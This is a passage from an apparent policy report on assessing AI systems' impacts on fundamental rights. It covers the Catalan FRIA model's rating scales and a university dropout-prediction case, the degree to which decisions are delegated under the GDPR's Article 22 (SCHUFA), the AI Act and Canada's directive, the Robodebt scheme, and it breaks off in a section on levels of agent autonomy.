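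An assessment has to count the chatbot's error because rights belong to individuals. Correct answers to everyone else don't help the woman at the closed shelter. The assessment also has to count the repeated scan, because no single user has much cause to complain and the harm is visible only across the whole population. HUDERIA also covers democracy and the rule of law, where broad and lasting effects on institutions can matter even if each person hardly notices them. One remedy is to drop the multiplication and require action whenever either seriousness or reach is at the top of its scale.

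### Choosing measures

The fourth element is the mitigation plan. The Council of Europe ranks possible measures in a "mitigation hierarchy": avoiding harm, mitigating it, restoring people to their earlier position and, last, compensating them.

The benefits office could avoid the harm from delays by continuing to pay flagged claimants until an investigator has finished. If it considers that too expensive, it could mitigate the harm with a deadline of five working days. It could restore a family's position by paying the arrears and persuading the landlord to withdraw the eviction notice. If the family has lost its home, the office could pay compensation, which the Council of Europe reserves for cases where the other measures are neither possible nor effective.

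Before launch, usually only avoidance and mitigation are relevant, because nobody has been harmed yet. The focus is therefore on the system's design, which Article 27 largely neglects. The assessors also return to the zero questions, because they now know much more about the risks. The finished plan names who is responsible for each measure and, where appropriate, explains how affected people can obtain a remedy.

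The organisation repeats the review throughout the system's life because both the software and the population can change. For example, if many tenants move into irregular work, unchanged software trained on older records may start to misjudge them.

### The Catalan rating scales

HUDERIA names the variables but does not define levels for them. *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025), written for the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, defines them. It builds on the method in Mantelero's 2024 article.

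The model has three phases. In the first, the assessors answer a questionnaire about the system, the rights it could affect, the existing controls and the people to involve. In the second, they rate four variables for each right on a four-level scale. In the third, they choose measures and repeat the rating.

| Level | Probability of harm | Exposure | Gravity | Effort to undo the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
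| Low | Unlikely or very unlikely | Few or very few of the people identified | Minor | No real difficulty, such as time spent correcting information |
| Medium | May occur | Some of them | Significant | Some difficulty, such as extra costs, fear or stress |
| High | Highly probable | Most of them | Serious | Serious difficulty, such as economic loss or worsening health |
| Very high | Very likely | Almost all of them | Serious or even irreversible | Impossible to undo, such as lasting illness or death |

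A four-by-four grid combines the first two variables into likelihood. A second grid combines gravity and effort into severity, and a third combines likelihood and severity into the overall impact on that right. Mantelero and colleagues prefer four levels partly because undecided assessors tend to choose the middle of a scale with an odd number of levels.

Exposure is rated only in relation to the people on whom the organisation will use the system. If a hospital uses a tool on 200 patients and could harm 150 of them, exposure is High, even though 150 people are a tiny part of the city. Unlike HUDERIA, the Catalan model counts the number of people affected towards likelihood, not severity. A harm to very few people can therefore have Very high severity, but the low exposure lowers its likelihood and may lower the overall rating too.

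The assessors do not combine the results for different rights. Mantelero and colleagues give the example of a system with a low impact on data protection and a high impact on freedom of expression. These do not average to a medium overall impact, because protecting people's data does not make up for restricting their speech. The assessment therefore gives a result for each right but none for the system as a whole, which is less convenient for a manager who wants a single figure.

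### A university predicts who will drop out

One of the four published cases is a planned platform for Spanish universities that would estimate each student's risk of dropping out. It would use historical records, information from earlier schools, enrolment forms, academic results and personal circumstances, such as whether the student has a job or a grant. Tutors would use the predictions to decide whom to advise. The AI Act treats systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk.

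In the original design, the platform displayed each student's risk as green, yellow or red. The published bands overlap, so a student with a 55% risk could be either yellow or red. During the assessment, the participants removed students' access to their own risk display because the colour could cause anxiety. They also limited teachers to combined figures for the whole class, to avoid stigmatising weaker students. Only tutors kept access to individual predictions.

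The assessors went through the EU Charter and found four rights at risk: human dignity, private and family life, data protection and non-discrimination. They concluded that the system did not affect the right to education because it did not restrict anyone's access. That reading is narrow, because a tutor who trusts a wrong prediction could still steer a capable student towards an easier course.

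The assessors were concerned that the model would harm students' dignity by misjudging those whose circumstances are missing from the data, such as those who need adapted teaching. They rated the probability of harm High, because the data did not cover every group, and exposure Low, because few students were involved. Together these gave a Medium likelihood. They rated gravity Medium, because the prediction could badly misrepresent a student's situation, and effort Medium, because staff could correct the problem with some difficulty. Severity and overall impact were therefore both Medium.

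The university then planned to withhold students' risk figures from them, give staff guidance on using the system, and have tutors use the predictions only to support their own decisions. These measures don't add the missing information, and the likelihood stayed at Medium. But they limit the harm a wrong prediction can do to a student, which fits the assessors' decision to lower the severity, and with it the overall rating, to Low.

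The residual risk is the rating after the measures. Assessors determine it by judging likelihood and severity again as if the measures were in place, then reading the result from the same grid. The table shows the ratings for all four rights.

| Right | Likelihood, before and after | Severity, before and after | Overall impact, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Medium, Medium | Medium, Low | Medium, Low |
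| Private and family life | Very high, High | Low, Low | Medium, Medium |
| Data protection | High, Medium | Medium, Medium | Medium, Medium |
| Non-discrimination | High, Medium | Medium, Medium | Medium, Medium |

The overall rating fell for only one right. For the other three (privacy, data protection and non-discrimination), the likelihood dropped by one level, but the scale is too coarse for this to change the overall rating. A reader who compared only the last column would wrongly conclude that the measures for these rights had no effect.

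The lower likelihood of discrimination is also a forecast. It depends on the university's planned periodic checks of the data and the model, and it will be wrong if those checks lapse or staff overlook a biased pattern. The participants found residual risk one of the hardest parts to assess. Their table gives no reasons for the new ratings, so an outsider can't tell why three sets of periodic checks lower the rating by one level rather than two.

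The case also shows how a measure that protects one right can put another at risk. The participants decided not to use health data about students with disabilities or special educational needs. This protects those students' privacy, but it also leaves out information about the adapted teaching they may need. That gap is one of several that contribute to the risk to dignity. Averaging the four ratings would have hidden this conflict.

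The case file lists students as the people affected, and families and teachers as others who should take part, but it records no consultation with any of them. The review consisted of an internal analysis (usually by a data protection officer), a discussion with an expert on the method, a group discussion among specialists from the participating organisations, and a final internal check.

Mantelero and colleagues report that experienced staff can complete a first round in two or three meetings of three hours each. This time commitment is modest for a university. But they also warn in the same publication that a layperson cannot carry out the assessment, which makes the estimate less reassuring for the small employers discussed in the previous section.

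### The software and the advice note

APDCAT released the model as a free desktop program on 7 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, outlines a six-step process in which users describe the system, select the affected rights, rate four variables for each, enter mitigation measures and obtain a recalculated residual risk. They can export the result as a PDF or Word file. The program runs on the user's own computer without connecting to a remote server, which should make organisations more willing to enter candid details.

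A program can combine the ratings consistently, but it cannot check whether they are right. If the benefits office wrongly enters Low for the gravity of a delayed payment, the program will reach the wrong conclusion even though its arithmetic is correct. APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters, and leaves the organisation responsible for analysing them.

Another danger of fixed forms is that they can reduce a FRIA to a simple checklist, a temptation ECNL calls "strong and inherently dangerous". Participants in the university case likewise concluded that checklists could not capture the different aspects of fundamental rights. Software that makes an assessment easier to start also makes it easier to finish without any discussion. Many organisations may still end up using such software. According to APDCAT's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry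 Form* (2025), the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities had adopted the underlying model by mid-2025.

Mantelero applies much the same method in the May 2026 advice note for EU-funded researchers. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) explains that researchers give each right one of the same four levels after considering the probability of harm, exposure, gravity and the effort needed for repair. They assign no numerical scores and do not average across rights, whereas the Canadian questionnaire adds up points.

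The ratings are deliberately given as labels, not numbers. The gap between Low and Medium may not equal the gap between High and Very high, so an average of the four labels would look more precise than the judgements behind it. A research team can still use the labels to see that a project threatens non-discrimination more than privacy, and start with non-discrimination.

The note also includes a worked case and examples of how AI can affect rights under 35 articles of the Charter. These could help a team that knows only about data protection rights.

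The note's influence will come mainly through research funding. Under its checklist, ethics reviewers should request an assessment if a proposal lacks one, so a research team could encounter the method before any deployer has to file a FRIA. Some of the material is already old. Rijo points out that the cited websites were last consulted between January and May 2024, and that the note does not mention the Digital Omnibus or the postponed dates.

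### The dispute over rating rights

Some legal scholars object to rating effects on rights at all. A right is a legal entitlement, which an organisation either respects or violates, and a court can find a violation without proof that anyone suffered harm. Risk matrices come from fields such as cybersecurity, where managers accept some losses because preventing them would cost too much. These scholars argue that an organisation that uses such a matrix will come to see a few violations as an acceptable part of doing business.

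Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, agree that a violation is a yes-or-no matter but do not accept the objection's conclusion, because an interference, meaning any act that touches a right, comes in degrees. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with that person's private life. Filming the person there is more serious, filming them at home through an open window is worse, and filming them in the toilet is among the most serious interferences. At some point on this scale, a judge will find a violation.

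Courts already assess how serious effects on rights are. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), which Malgieri and Santos cite, the EU's Court of Justice held that judging a limitation on privacy involves measuring how serious the interference is, and that the public interest behind the limitation must be proportionate to that seriousness. Lawyers who reject all grading of effects on rights would therefore struggle to explain how courts apply the proportionality test.

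A remaining worry is that staff will treat a low rating as permission. Defenders of the Catalan model reply that the ratings only set priorities. Assessors first rate the effect on each right, then ask whether a competing interest is important enough to justify it. Mantelero and colleagues describe this balancing test as external to the rating because it concerns the importance of the interests, not the level of risk.

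Two versions of the benefits software show how rating an impact should be kept separate from judging whether it is lawful. In one, the software uses claimants' ethnic origin to score them. Equality law forbids this, even if the assessors rate the impact Low because ethnic origin changes only a handful of scores. In the other, the software uses lawful data but flags some honest claims by mistake, which delays them. If the assessors rate this impact High, the office should deal with the delays before lower-rated problems such as confusing letters. To find out whether the delays are lawful, it still has to ask whether they are necessary, whether a less intrusive check would work, and whether the money saved justifies what claimants go through.

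The reply is sound in principle, but the published model does not fully separate the two judgements. Mantelero and colleagues let developers repeat the cycle of rating and mitigation until the residual risk is acceptable and then release the system, so the rating helps to decide whether the system goes ahead. Under the model, a risk also counts as acceptable to the extent that the law requires the feature causing it, although a statute can itself breach fundamental rights.

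The university case study has a similar weakness. It contains no balancing of rights, although Mantelero and colleagues cite it as an example in which benefits for the right to education make some effect on privacy and data protection acceptable. It goes from the residual ratings to general comments and mentions the right to education only to conclude that the system does not affect it. A student who wanted to contest the monitoring would find the ratings but not the argument meant to justify them.

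HUDERIA is open to the objection at an earlier stage, because assessors compare the system's benefits with its risks during triage. Taxpayers may receive the benefits while claimants bear the risks. The separate question about compatibility with human rights is meant to prevent one group from being harmed for another's benefit, but it can do so only if the assessors answer it independently of the comparison.

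Malgieri and Santos also criticise many methods for explaining severity with near-synonyms such as "gravity", "intensity" and "magnitude", a problem that remains even when an assessor keeps the judgements apart. To choose between Medium and High gravity on the Catalan scale, an assessor has to distinguish "significant" from "serious" harm, and the scale offers no further test. The examples for the effort variable are more concrete, but most of them concern money or health. They help an assessor rate the harm from a delayed benefit payment, but are little use when someone stops attending demonstrations because of facial recognition cameras.

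Malgieri and Santos instead propose assessing severity through several parameters, including what legislation and case law indicate, how sensitive the matter is to individuals and groups, and what consequences follow. This would take longer, and experts would still have to use judgement. But two assessors who disagreed could identify what they disagreed about more easily than if one had written only "significant" and the other "serious".

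Better scales would not settle whether a use of AI is lawful or proportionate. The tables at the end of the Catalan template have columns for likelihood, severity, overall impact and mitigation measures, but none for lawfulness or proportionality, so an assessor can fill in every cell without recording a judgement on either.

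## How much of a decision is delegated to the system

How badly an error hurts someone depends on what the organisation does with the system's output. Suppose a benefits office's software wrongly gives an honest family a high fraud-risk score. The family loses nothing if the score only determines which clerk opens their file, but they can lose a month's rent money if it stops their payment. An assessor can't reliably rate the impact without knowing how the office uses the score.

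### Following one claim

An assessor can establish what an office has delegated by following a claim from intake to appeal. At the benefits office, a family applies and a clerk checks that the form is complete. The software scores the claim, and an investigator looks at it if the score is above the threshold. The office then pays or refuses. A family that disagrees can ask for an internal review and then appeal to a tribunal. The assessor records who or what performs each step and marks every step that uses the software's output.

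A system's output may influence a decision at more points than the project team remembers. A score may set the order of the queue, appear on a caseworker's screen, and still be in the file when a colleague reviews the refusal. The last of these is easy to miss, and it matters because the reviewer is supposed to look at the claim afresh.

At each marked point, the assessor asks what happens if nobody acts. Suppose the investigator is ill for two weeks. If the office keeps paying in the meantime, the software has only suggested an inquiry, but if the payment stays on hold, the software has suspended a benefit, whatever the process chart calls that step. The assessor should also ask what happens if the claimant does nothing, because a system that sends letters can end claims if leaving a letter unanswered closes the claim.

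To establish how much of a decision is delegated, assessors have to look at practice as well as the manual. Useful figures include how many claims cross the threshold and how often the outcome differs from the software's output. If caseworkers follow the software in 990 of 1,000 cases, the software may be very accurate, or the caseworkers may have no time to disagree. What makes a human review meaningful is a separate question, but a figure this high shows that the question needs to be asked.

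The assessor should also record who sets the threshold. A manager who lowers it from 80 to 70 could double the number of suspended payments without changing the software or reviewing any claims.

### From preparing a file to deciding finally

The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* lists five things a computer system can do in an administrative decision: automate part of the fact-finding, guide an official through the facts and the law, recommend a decision, make an interim assessment, or make the decision itself. For a rights-impact assessment, grouping these uses by what happens as a result of the output is more useful.

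| Degree of delegation | What the system does | If nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a file | Gathers, sorts or summarises material | The claim waits for an official |
| Ranking | Puts people in order of need, merit or suspicion | Staff work down the list, and may never reach the end |
| Recommending | Proposes an outcome to an official | Nothing happens until the official decides |
| Deciding subject to review | Produces an outcome that an official can change | The outcome stands |
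| Deciding finally | Produces an outcome that nobody in the organisation will reconsider | The outcome stands unless a court or tribunal overturns it |

The order of the table does not strictly match the risk of harm. A summary that omits a doctor's letter can cause someone to lose a claim as surely as a recommendation to refuse it, and the official is less likely to notice. When resources are scarce, ranking can amount to deciding. If a city has 200 vacant flats and 3,000 applicants, the order of the list determines who gets a home, even though an official signs every lease.

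### "Solely" automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice set out three conditions that must all be met for the article to apply: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The court read the article as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains.

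The GDPR allows three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and sets safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The court held that a national law authorising such decisions must guarantee the same rights.

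Because the rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, it might seem easy to avoid by having a person take the last step. The SCHUFA case tested one version of this approach. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, gives lenders a score that predicts how likely someone is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

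The CJEU held that producing SCHUFA's credit score was itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The ruling relied on the German referring court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. Human involvement at the bank did not take the score outside Article 22, since SCHUFA had already calculated it automatically.

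According to a Verfassungsblog (2023) commentary, the uncertain question was whether a score counts as a decision. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produces its scores automatically, or that refusing credit is the kind of decision the article covers. The judges' strongest reason for treating the score as a decision was that, if only the bank's refusal counted, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank generally could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

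In the case before the court, a low score nearly always led to refusal. A bank that followed low scores 70% of the time would be harder to classify under the ruling. The finding also concerned only low scores, so an office should measure separately how often its decisions follow unfavourable outputs. An overall agreement rate can look moderate even when almost everyone with a low score is refused.

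It is also unclear how far the reasoning applies when one organisation both produces the score and acts on it. The judges stressed that three parties were involved and that one held the information while another refused the loan. A benefits office that runs its own model has the information and makes the decision, so the claimant at least knows whom to ask. The broad reading of "decision" still suggests that the office's score is covered, but a court could treat the two situations differently.

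### Preparatory tasks under the AI Act

The AI Act exempts some systems because they play little part in decisions. Under Article 6(3), a system in one of the sensitive areas of Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier decision patterns but not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review, or perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

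The Act's preamble gives fairly simple examples. It classes sorting incoming documents into categories and spotting duplicate applications as narrow procedural tasks, and indexing files, searching them and translating initial documents as preparatory tasks.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically uses personal data to evaluate things about them such as their economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. This rule has some of the same effect as the SCHUFA ruling, because a provider can't escape the high-risk duties by calling a score of someone's reliability "preparatory", even if an official makes every decision.

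The profiling rule does not cover preparatory tools that make mistakes without evaluating anyone. For example, software might translate a claimant's letter and turn "my hours were cut in March" into "my hours were in March". The caseworker sees nothing wrong with the file and refuses the claim. Nobody profiled the claimant, and the provider could argue that the tool only does preparatory work. It would have to show that the tool does not materially influence outcomes, which is doubtful when nobody checks the translation. But the provider makes this judgement itself and documents it before the system goes on the market, when it may know little about how a particular office will use it.

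### Canada's wider net and HUDERIA's sliding scale

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point in the process, even if an officer makes the final decision. This includes a system that produces a summary of a client's information for officers to use in determining eligibility. Pilots are also covered if their outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. The directive applies to systems with or without AI, and it treats starting an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision.

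The Government of Canada excludes systems that automate calculations or apply straightforward criteria set out in legislation, such as a minimum age of 18. The reasoning is that these systems take over no judgement, because the law leaves none to exercise. The computer in the earlier example, which rejects every household with savings above a fixed limit, is out of scope if a regulation sets the limit but in scope if the department worked out the limit from its own experience. This leaves a gap, because a clerk's error in typing a family's savings would affect the family in the same way under either system.

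HUDERIA has no such boundary. In question C.7.1, the Council of Europe asks how far a system directly takes, reviews or substantially informs decisions or actions that may affect human rights, and how this changes the level of risk. The closer the system is to the decision, the higher the risk may be. The word "reviews" is useful because assessors tend to look for systems that act before an official does. Software that checks caseworkers' approvals and sends unusual ones back for a second look could push an office towards refusals without proposing any.

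| Test | What it asks | Who answers first | What follows | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Does automated processing alone produce a decision with legal or similarly significant effects? | The organisation | A prohibition, unless an exception applies | Outputs that influence an official less strongly |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Does a system in a listed area do only minor work, without profiling anyone? | The provider | Exemption from the high-risk duties | Faulty preparation; rules too simple to count as AI |
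| Canada's directive | Does the system replace or assist judgement in an administrative decision? | The federal department | The AIA and the directive's other requirements | Calculations and criteria fixed by law |
| HUDERIA, C.7.1 | How close is the system to the decision or action? | Whoever carries out the assessment | A higher or lower view of the risk | Anything the assessor underrates, since there is no threshold |

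### One model, four uses

In the earlier example, the benefits office's software wrongly flagged 1,200 honest claims a year. Suppose the office could use the same model, with the same errors, in four ways.

In the first case, the office uses the score to sort files. Claims with high scores go to its most experienced caseworkers, who don't see the score and work to the same deadline as everyone else. The 1,200 claimants may even get better service. But if the experienced team falls behind, these claimants wait longer than others. The main right at stake is non-discrimination, so the office has to check whether any delays fall mainly on one group, such as tenants with foreign qualifications or irregular work.

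The second is the original arrangement, in which a high score holds up payment until an investigator has finished. 1,200 honest families wait for their rent money while an investigator goes through their bank statements, which engages their rights to private life and to social and housing assistance. The score triggers the hold without anyone deciding on it, so the hold could itself be a decision under Article 22, even though the office may describe the score as a way of prioritising work.

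In the third case, the software recommends that a caseworker grant or refuse the claim. If caseworkers correct half of the wrong recommendations, 600 honest claimants lose their benefit. The claimant's right to be heard becomes more important here, because the caseworker weighs her explanation of a month of unusual income against a recommendation that she may never see and so cannot answer.

In the fourth, the software sends a refusal when the score is above the threshold, and an official looks at the claim only if the claimant asks for a review. All 1,200 receive refusals. If 200 of them ask for a review and every one succeeds, the other 1,000 still go without money they are legally entitled to. Correcting errors now depends almost entirely on the right to an effective remedy, which helps only people who understand the letter and have the energy to challenge it.

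| Use of the model | Degree of delegation | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act | Canada's test, if the office were federal | HUDERIA, C.7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting files | Preparing a file | Probably does not apply | High-risk | In scope | Peripheral |
| Choosing whom to investigate | Ranking, with an automatic hold on payment | Probably applies to the hold | High-risk | In scope | Close |
| Recommending refusals | Recommending | Depends on how strongly caseworkers rely on it | High-risk | In scope | Close |
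| Refusing automatically | Deciding subject to review | Applies | High-risk | In scope | Takes the decision |

The AI Act column is the same for all four arrangements because the model evaluates people's eligibility for a public benefit, which is an Annex III use, and does so by profiling them. The result under Canada's test is also the same for all four, since a score about a client is within scope however the department uses it. Both results are defensible, but a reader can't tell from either label which arrangement the office has chosen, so the map of the decision has to show it.

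It also has to stay current, because a single change in the settings might move a system from the first arrangement to the fourth. The Government of Canada treats an existing system as a new one if a change in its scope or function could affect the decision.

### Whether an official may hand over the power

None of these tests checks whether the office is legally allowed to let a machine decide. For a public body, the assessor should ask that question first. A statute usually gives a power to a minister, an agency head or an authorised officer, who can't delegate it to just any person or system.

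Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor any margin of judgement in the case. A permit's speed limit might qualify if it follows mechanically from the vehicle's weight, but a decision on whether a family's hardship is exceptional would not.

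A different German provision, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, covers social benefits, including housing benefit. It permits full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the claimant reports and the automatic procedure would not detect. For claimants, this protection is more useful than a general right to ask for human involvement, because it obliges the authority to read what they wrote.

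An Australian case shows what can happen without a clear rule. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter in which the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of about 839,000 Australian dollars, including an estimate of the interest on his debt. He paid it, but the tax office later demanded more interest and said nobody had decided to waive it. An officer had entered details into a template, and the resulting letter did not reflect anything the officer had concluded.

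The Full Federal Court sided with the tax office by two to one. The majority thought a decision required someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and to communicate it, and that no one had reached such a conclusion. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the law's idea of a decision had to keep up with automation, and that an authority should not be able to disown what it had presented as its decision by citing what its officer had been thinking.

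On the majority's view, there is no decision without a human conclusion, so a claimant may be unable to hold an agency to a favourable letter and may have trouble seeking review of an unfavourable one. Legislatures can avoid this by providing that a computer's output counts as the official's decision. For example, section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treats the results as the head's own.

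A statute that lets a computer refuse claims does not let it refuse them on grounds that no official could use. Housing-benefit law sets conditions that a family either meets or doesn't, and none of them concerns whether the family resembles other people who turned out to be ineligible. The fourth arrangement at the benefits office would therefore probably be unlawful even if the law permitted full automation.

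### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid social security benefits. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system took a person's employment income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

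The calculation gives the wrong result for anyone whose work is irregular. Suppose a student earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Averaging her 13,000 dollars over 26 fortnights gives 500 dollars a fortnight. The system would count that 500 dollars as undeclared income in every fortnight she was on benefits.

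According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the scheme required people to explain the discrepancy, and those who failed to do so were determined to owe a debt. Someone who had moved house, had lost old payslips or did not understand the letter became a debtor by default. The government then took the money out of later benefit payments, tax refunds and bank accounts.

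Officials used to review the data before a debt was raised. A public inquiry found that in one phase of Robodebt there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", as AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) reports. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, the aim was to start as many cases in a week as the department usually started in a year. The technology was primitive, and the inquiry called the system "extremely rigid" because it could only follow its coded rules until someone changed them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

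The Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. The government collected about 751 million dollars from about 381,000 of them, nearly 2,000 dollars each on average. The judge also referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

The government admitted in the proceedings that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging. Under the court's 2021 declaration, a debt decision was invalid if the benefit depended on fortnightly income, the government assumed a higher income than the person had reported, it relied only on averaged tax data, and it had no other evidence for the assumption. These conditions apply whether or not a computer made the decision, so a clerk who had averaged the figures by hand would have had no more right to demand the money. Section 6A allowed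 a program to make decisions, but only those that the department itself had the power to make.

In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not fit the legislation, which was based on actual fortnightly income. A memorandum to ministers in February 2015 noted that the law would need to change. By early March, the draft cabinet proposal did not mention averaging. It stated that no legislation was required and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The Federal Court of Australia took this account from the inquiry's report.

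Appeals did not stop the scheme either. A tribunal rejected averaging in many cases, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the government went on using the method on everyone else. A map of a decision should therefore show who reads the tribunal's rulings and who can change the system in response, as well as the claimant's option to appeal.

A class action settled for about 112 million dollars in 2021. The judge who approved the settlement thought there was little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. Documents that the inquiry later made public cast doubt on that view, and claimants added an allegation of misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. That claim never went to trial. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement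 of up to 548.5 million dollars, including 475 million in compensation.

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the compensation and puts the total cost to the government at more than 2.4 billion dollars. The unlawful debts and the two settlements add up to about that sum, so most of it appears to be money that people never lawfully owed. In the budget package that introduced the scheme, the government had promised savings of 1.7 billion dollars over five years.

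An impact assessment might not have caught all this, because the tests described above give mixed results. Averaging follows rules that people wrote, so the AI Act might not treat the software as AI. Canada's test would cover it, because averaging replaced an official's judgement about what someone had earned. But a department that believed the law prescribed this calculation could have placed it under the exclusion for automated calculations. To classify the system correctly, the assessor would have needed the legal advice that the officials left out.

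Some of the inquiry's recommendations address that weakness. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful, and that any legal advice on the point accompany the proposal when it goes to other agencies or cabinet ministers. An assessor could borrow both requirements. The commission also recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with published rules and algorithms and a clear path to review, and a body with power to audit automated decisions. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government undertook to consider both.

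In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney expects the reforms to protect individuals better but to do little about the structural reasons governments build such schemes. The history supports that doubt, because the Department of Social Services had legal advice on the central problem before the scheme began, yet the proposal went to the cabinet without it.

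## How autonomously the system acts

The Robodebt software did its damage with almost no autonomy, since it applied one formula to everyone. An AI agent's actions are harder for an assessor to predict. Suppose a city housing office asks an agent to deal with this month's rent arrears. The agent might read one tenant's file, calculate the debt, write a letter and propose instalments, then take different steps in a different order for the next tenant. Nobody at the office can list in advance everything it will do, but the assessor can still find out when a person steps in and what the agent could do before then.

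### What to measure

The most direct measure of autonomy is the number of steps the agent takes between human inputs. This number matters because a mistake in one step can carry over into later ones. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and never corrects itself, it has about a 61% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. If an officer checks the work every ten steps, each batch has about a 90% chance of having no mistakes, and the officer can stop a faulty batch before later steps build on it. The assessor should look at the longest runs in the log as well as the average, since an agent that usually stops after five steps may occasionally take 300.

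How much damage an agent can do in a given number of steps depends on the tools and accounts it can use. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow, and autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to pursue a goal. IMDA sorts tools by what they can reach (only a closed test environment, the organisation's own systems or outside services) and by whether the agent can only read data or also change it. Some agents operate a computer and browser directly, so they can do almost anything an employee could do on the same computer.

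In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) similarly distinguish an agent's autonomy from what it can do. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has high autonomy in their sense, though it can do little to anyone.

An assessor also needs to know which actions the office can undo, and how quickly. Staff can correct a wrongly recorded payment in a minute, but they can't fully undo the effect of a letter threatening eviction once the tenant has read it. In IMDA's list of risk factors, wide permissions and irreversible actions increase the impact of an error, while greater autonomy increases its likelihood. An assessor using HUDERIA can therefore consider permissions and reversibility when rating severity, and autonomy when rating probability.

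If an agent can start tasks by itself, the number of steps it takes may have no natural limit. For example, an agent could check every rent account each night and act on what it finds without being asked. It may also be able to start other agents and give them part of the job. IMDA warns that login systems designed for a single individual work poorly with agents that create other agents, which makes it harder to establish afterwards on whose authority one of them acted.

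Finally, the assessment should record whether the system changes after the office starts using it. A supplier can replace the underlying model overnight. Some systems keep learning from new data, which the Council of Europe lists as a risk factor because real-time adaptation can introduce or amplify bias. Others keep the same model but store notes from earlier cases, so an agent that once recorded "tenant unreliable" may treat that tenant differently a year later.

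### Ten levels, four functions

Engineers were grading automation long before there were AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment by remote control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the idea of ten levels but stopped giving one level to a whole system. They divided the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level:

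- **Information acquisition** is collecting the data, such as a tenant's payments and messages.
- **Information analysis** is working out what the data mean, such as how much the tenant owes.
- **Decision and action selection** is choosing what to do, such as sending a reminder or offering instalments.
- **Action implementation** is doing it, such as posting the letter.

| Level | What the computer does |
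|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
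| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The scale's wording fits decisions best. Parasuraman and colleagues modify it somewhat for the other functions, and the number of usable levels varies by function.

The boundary between levels 5 and 6 matters most for affected people, because if no officer responds, a level 6 system sends all the letters, while a level 5 system sends none.

### Five roles for the user

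Feng and colleagues grade an agent by the part that remains for its user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can control it |
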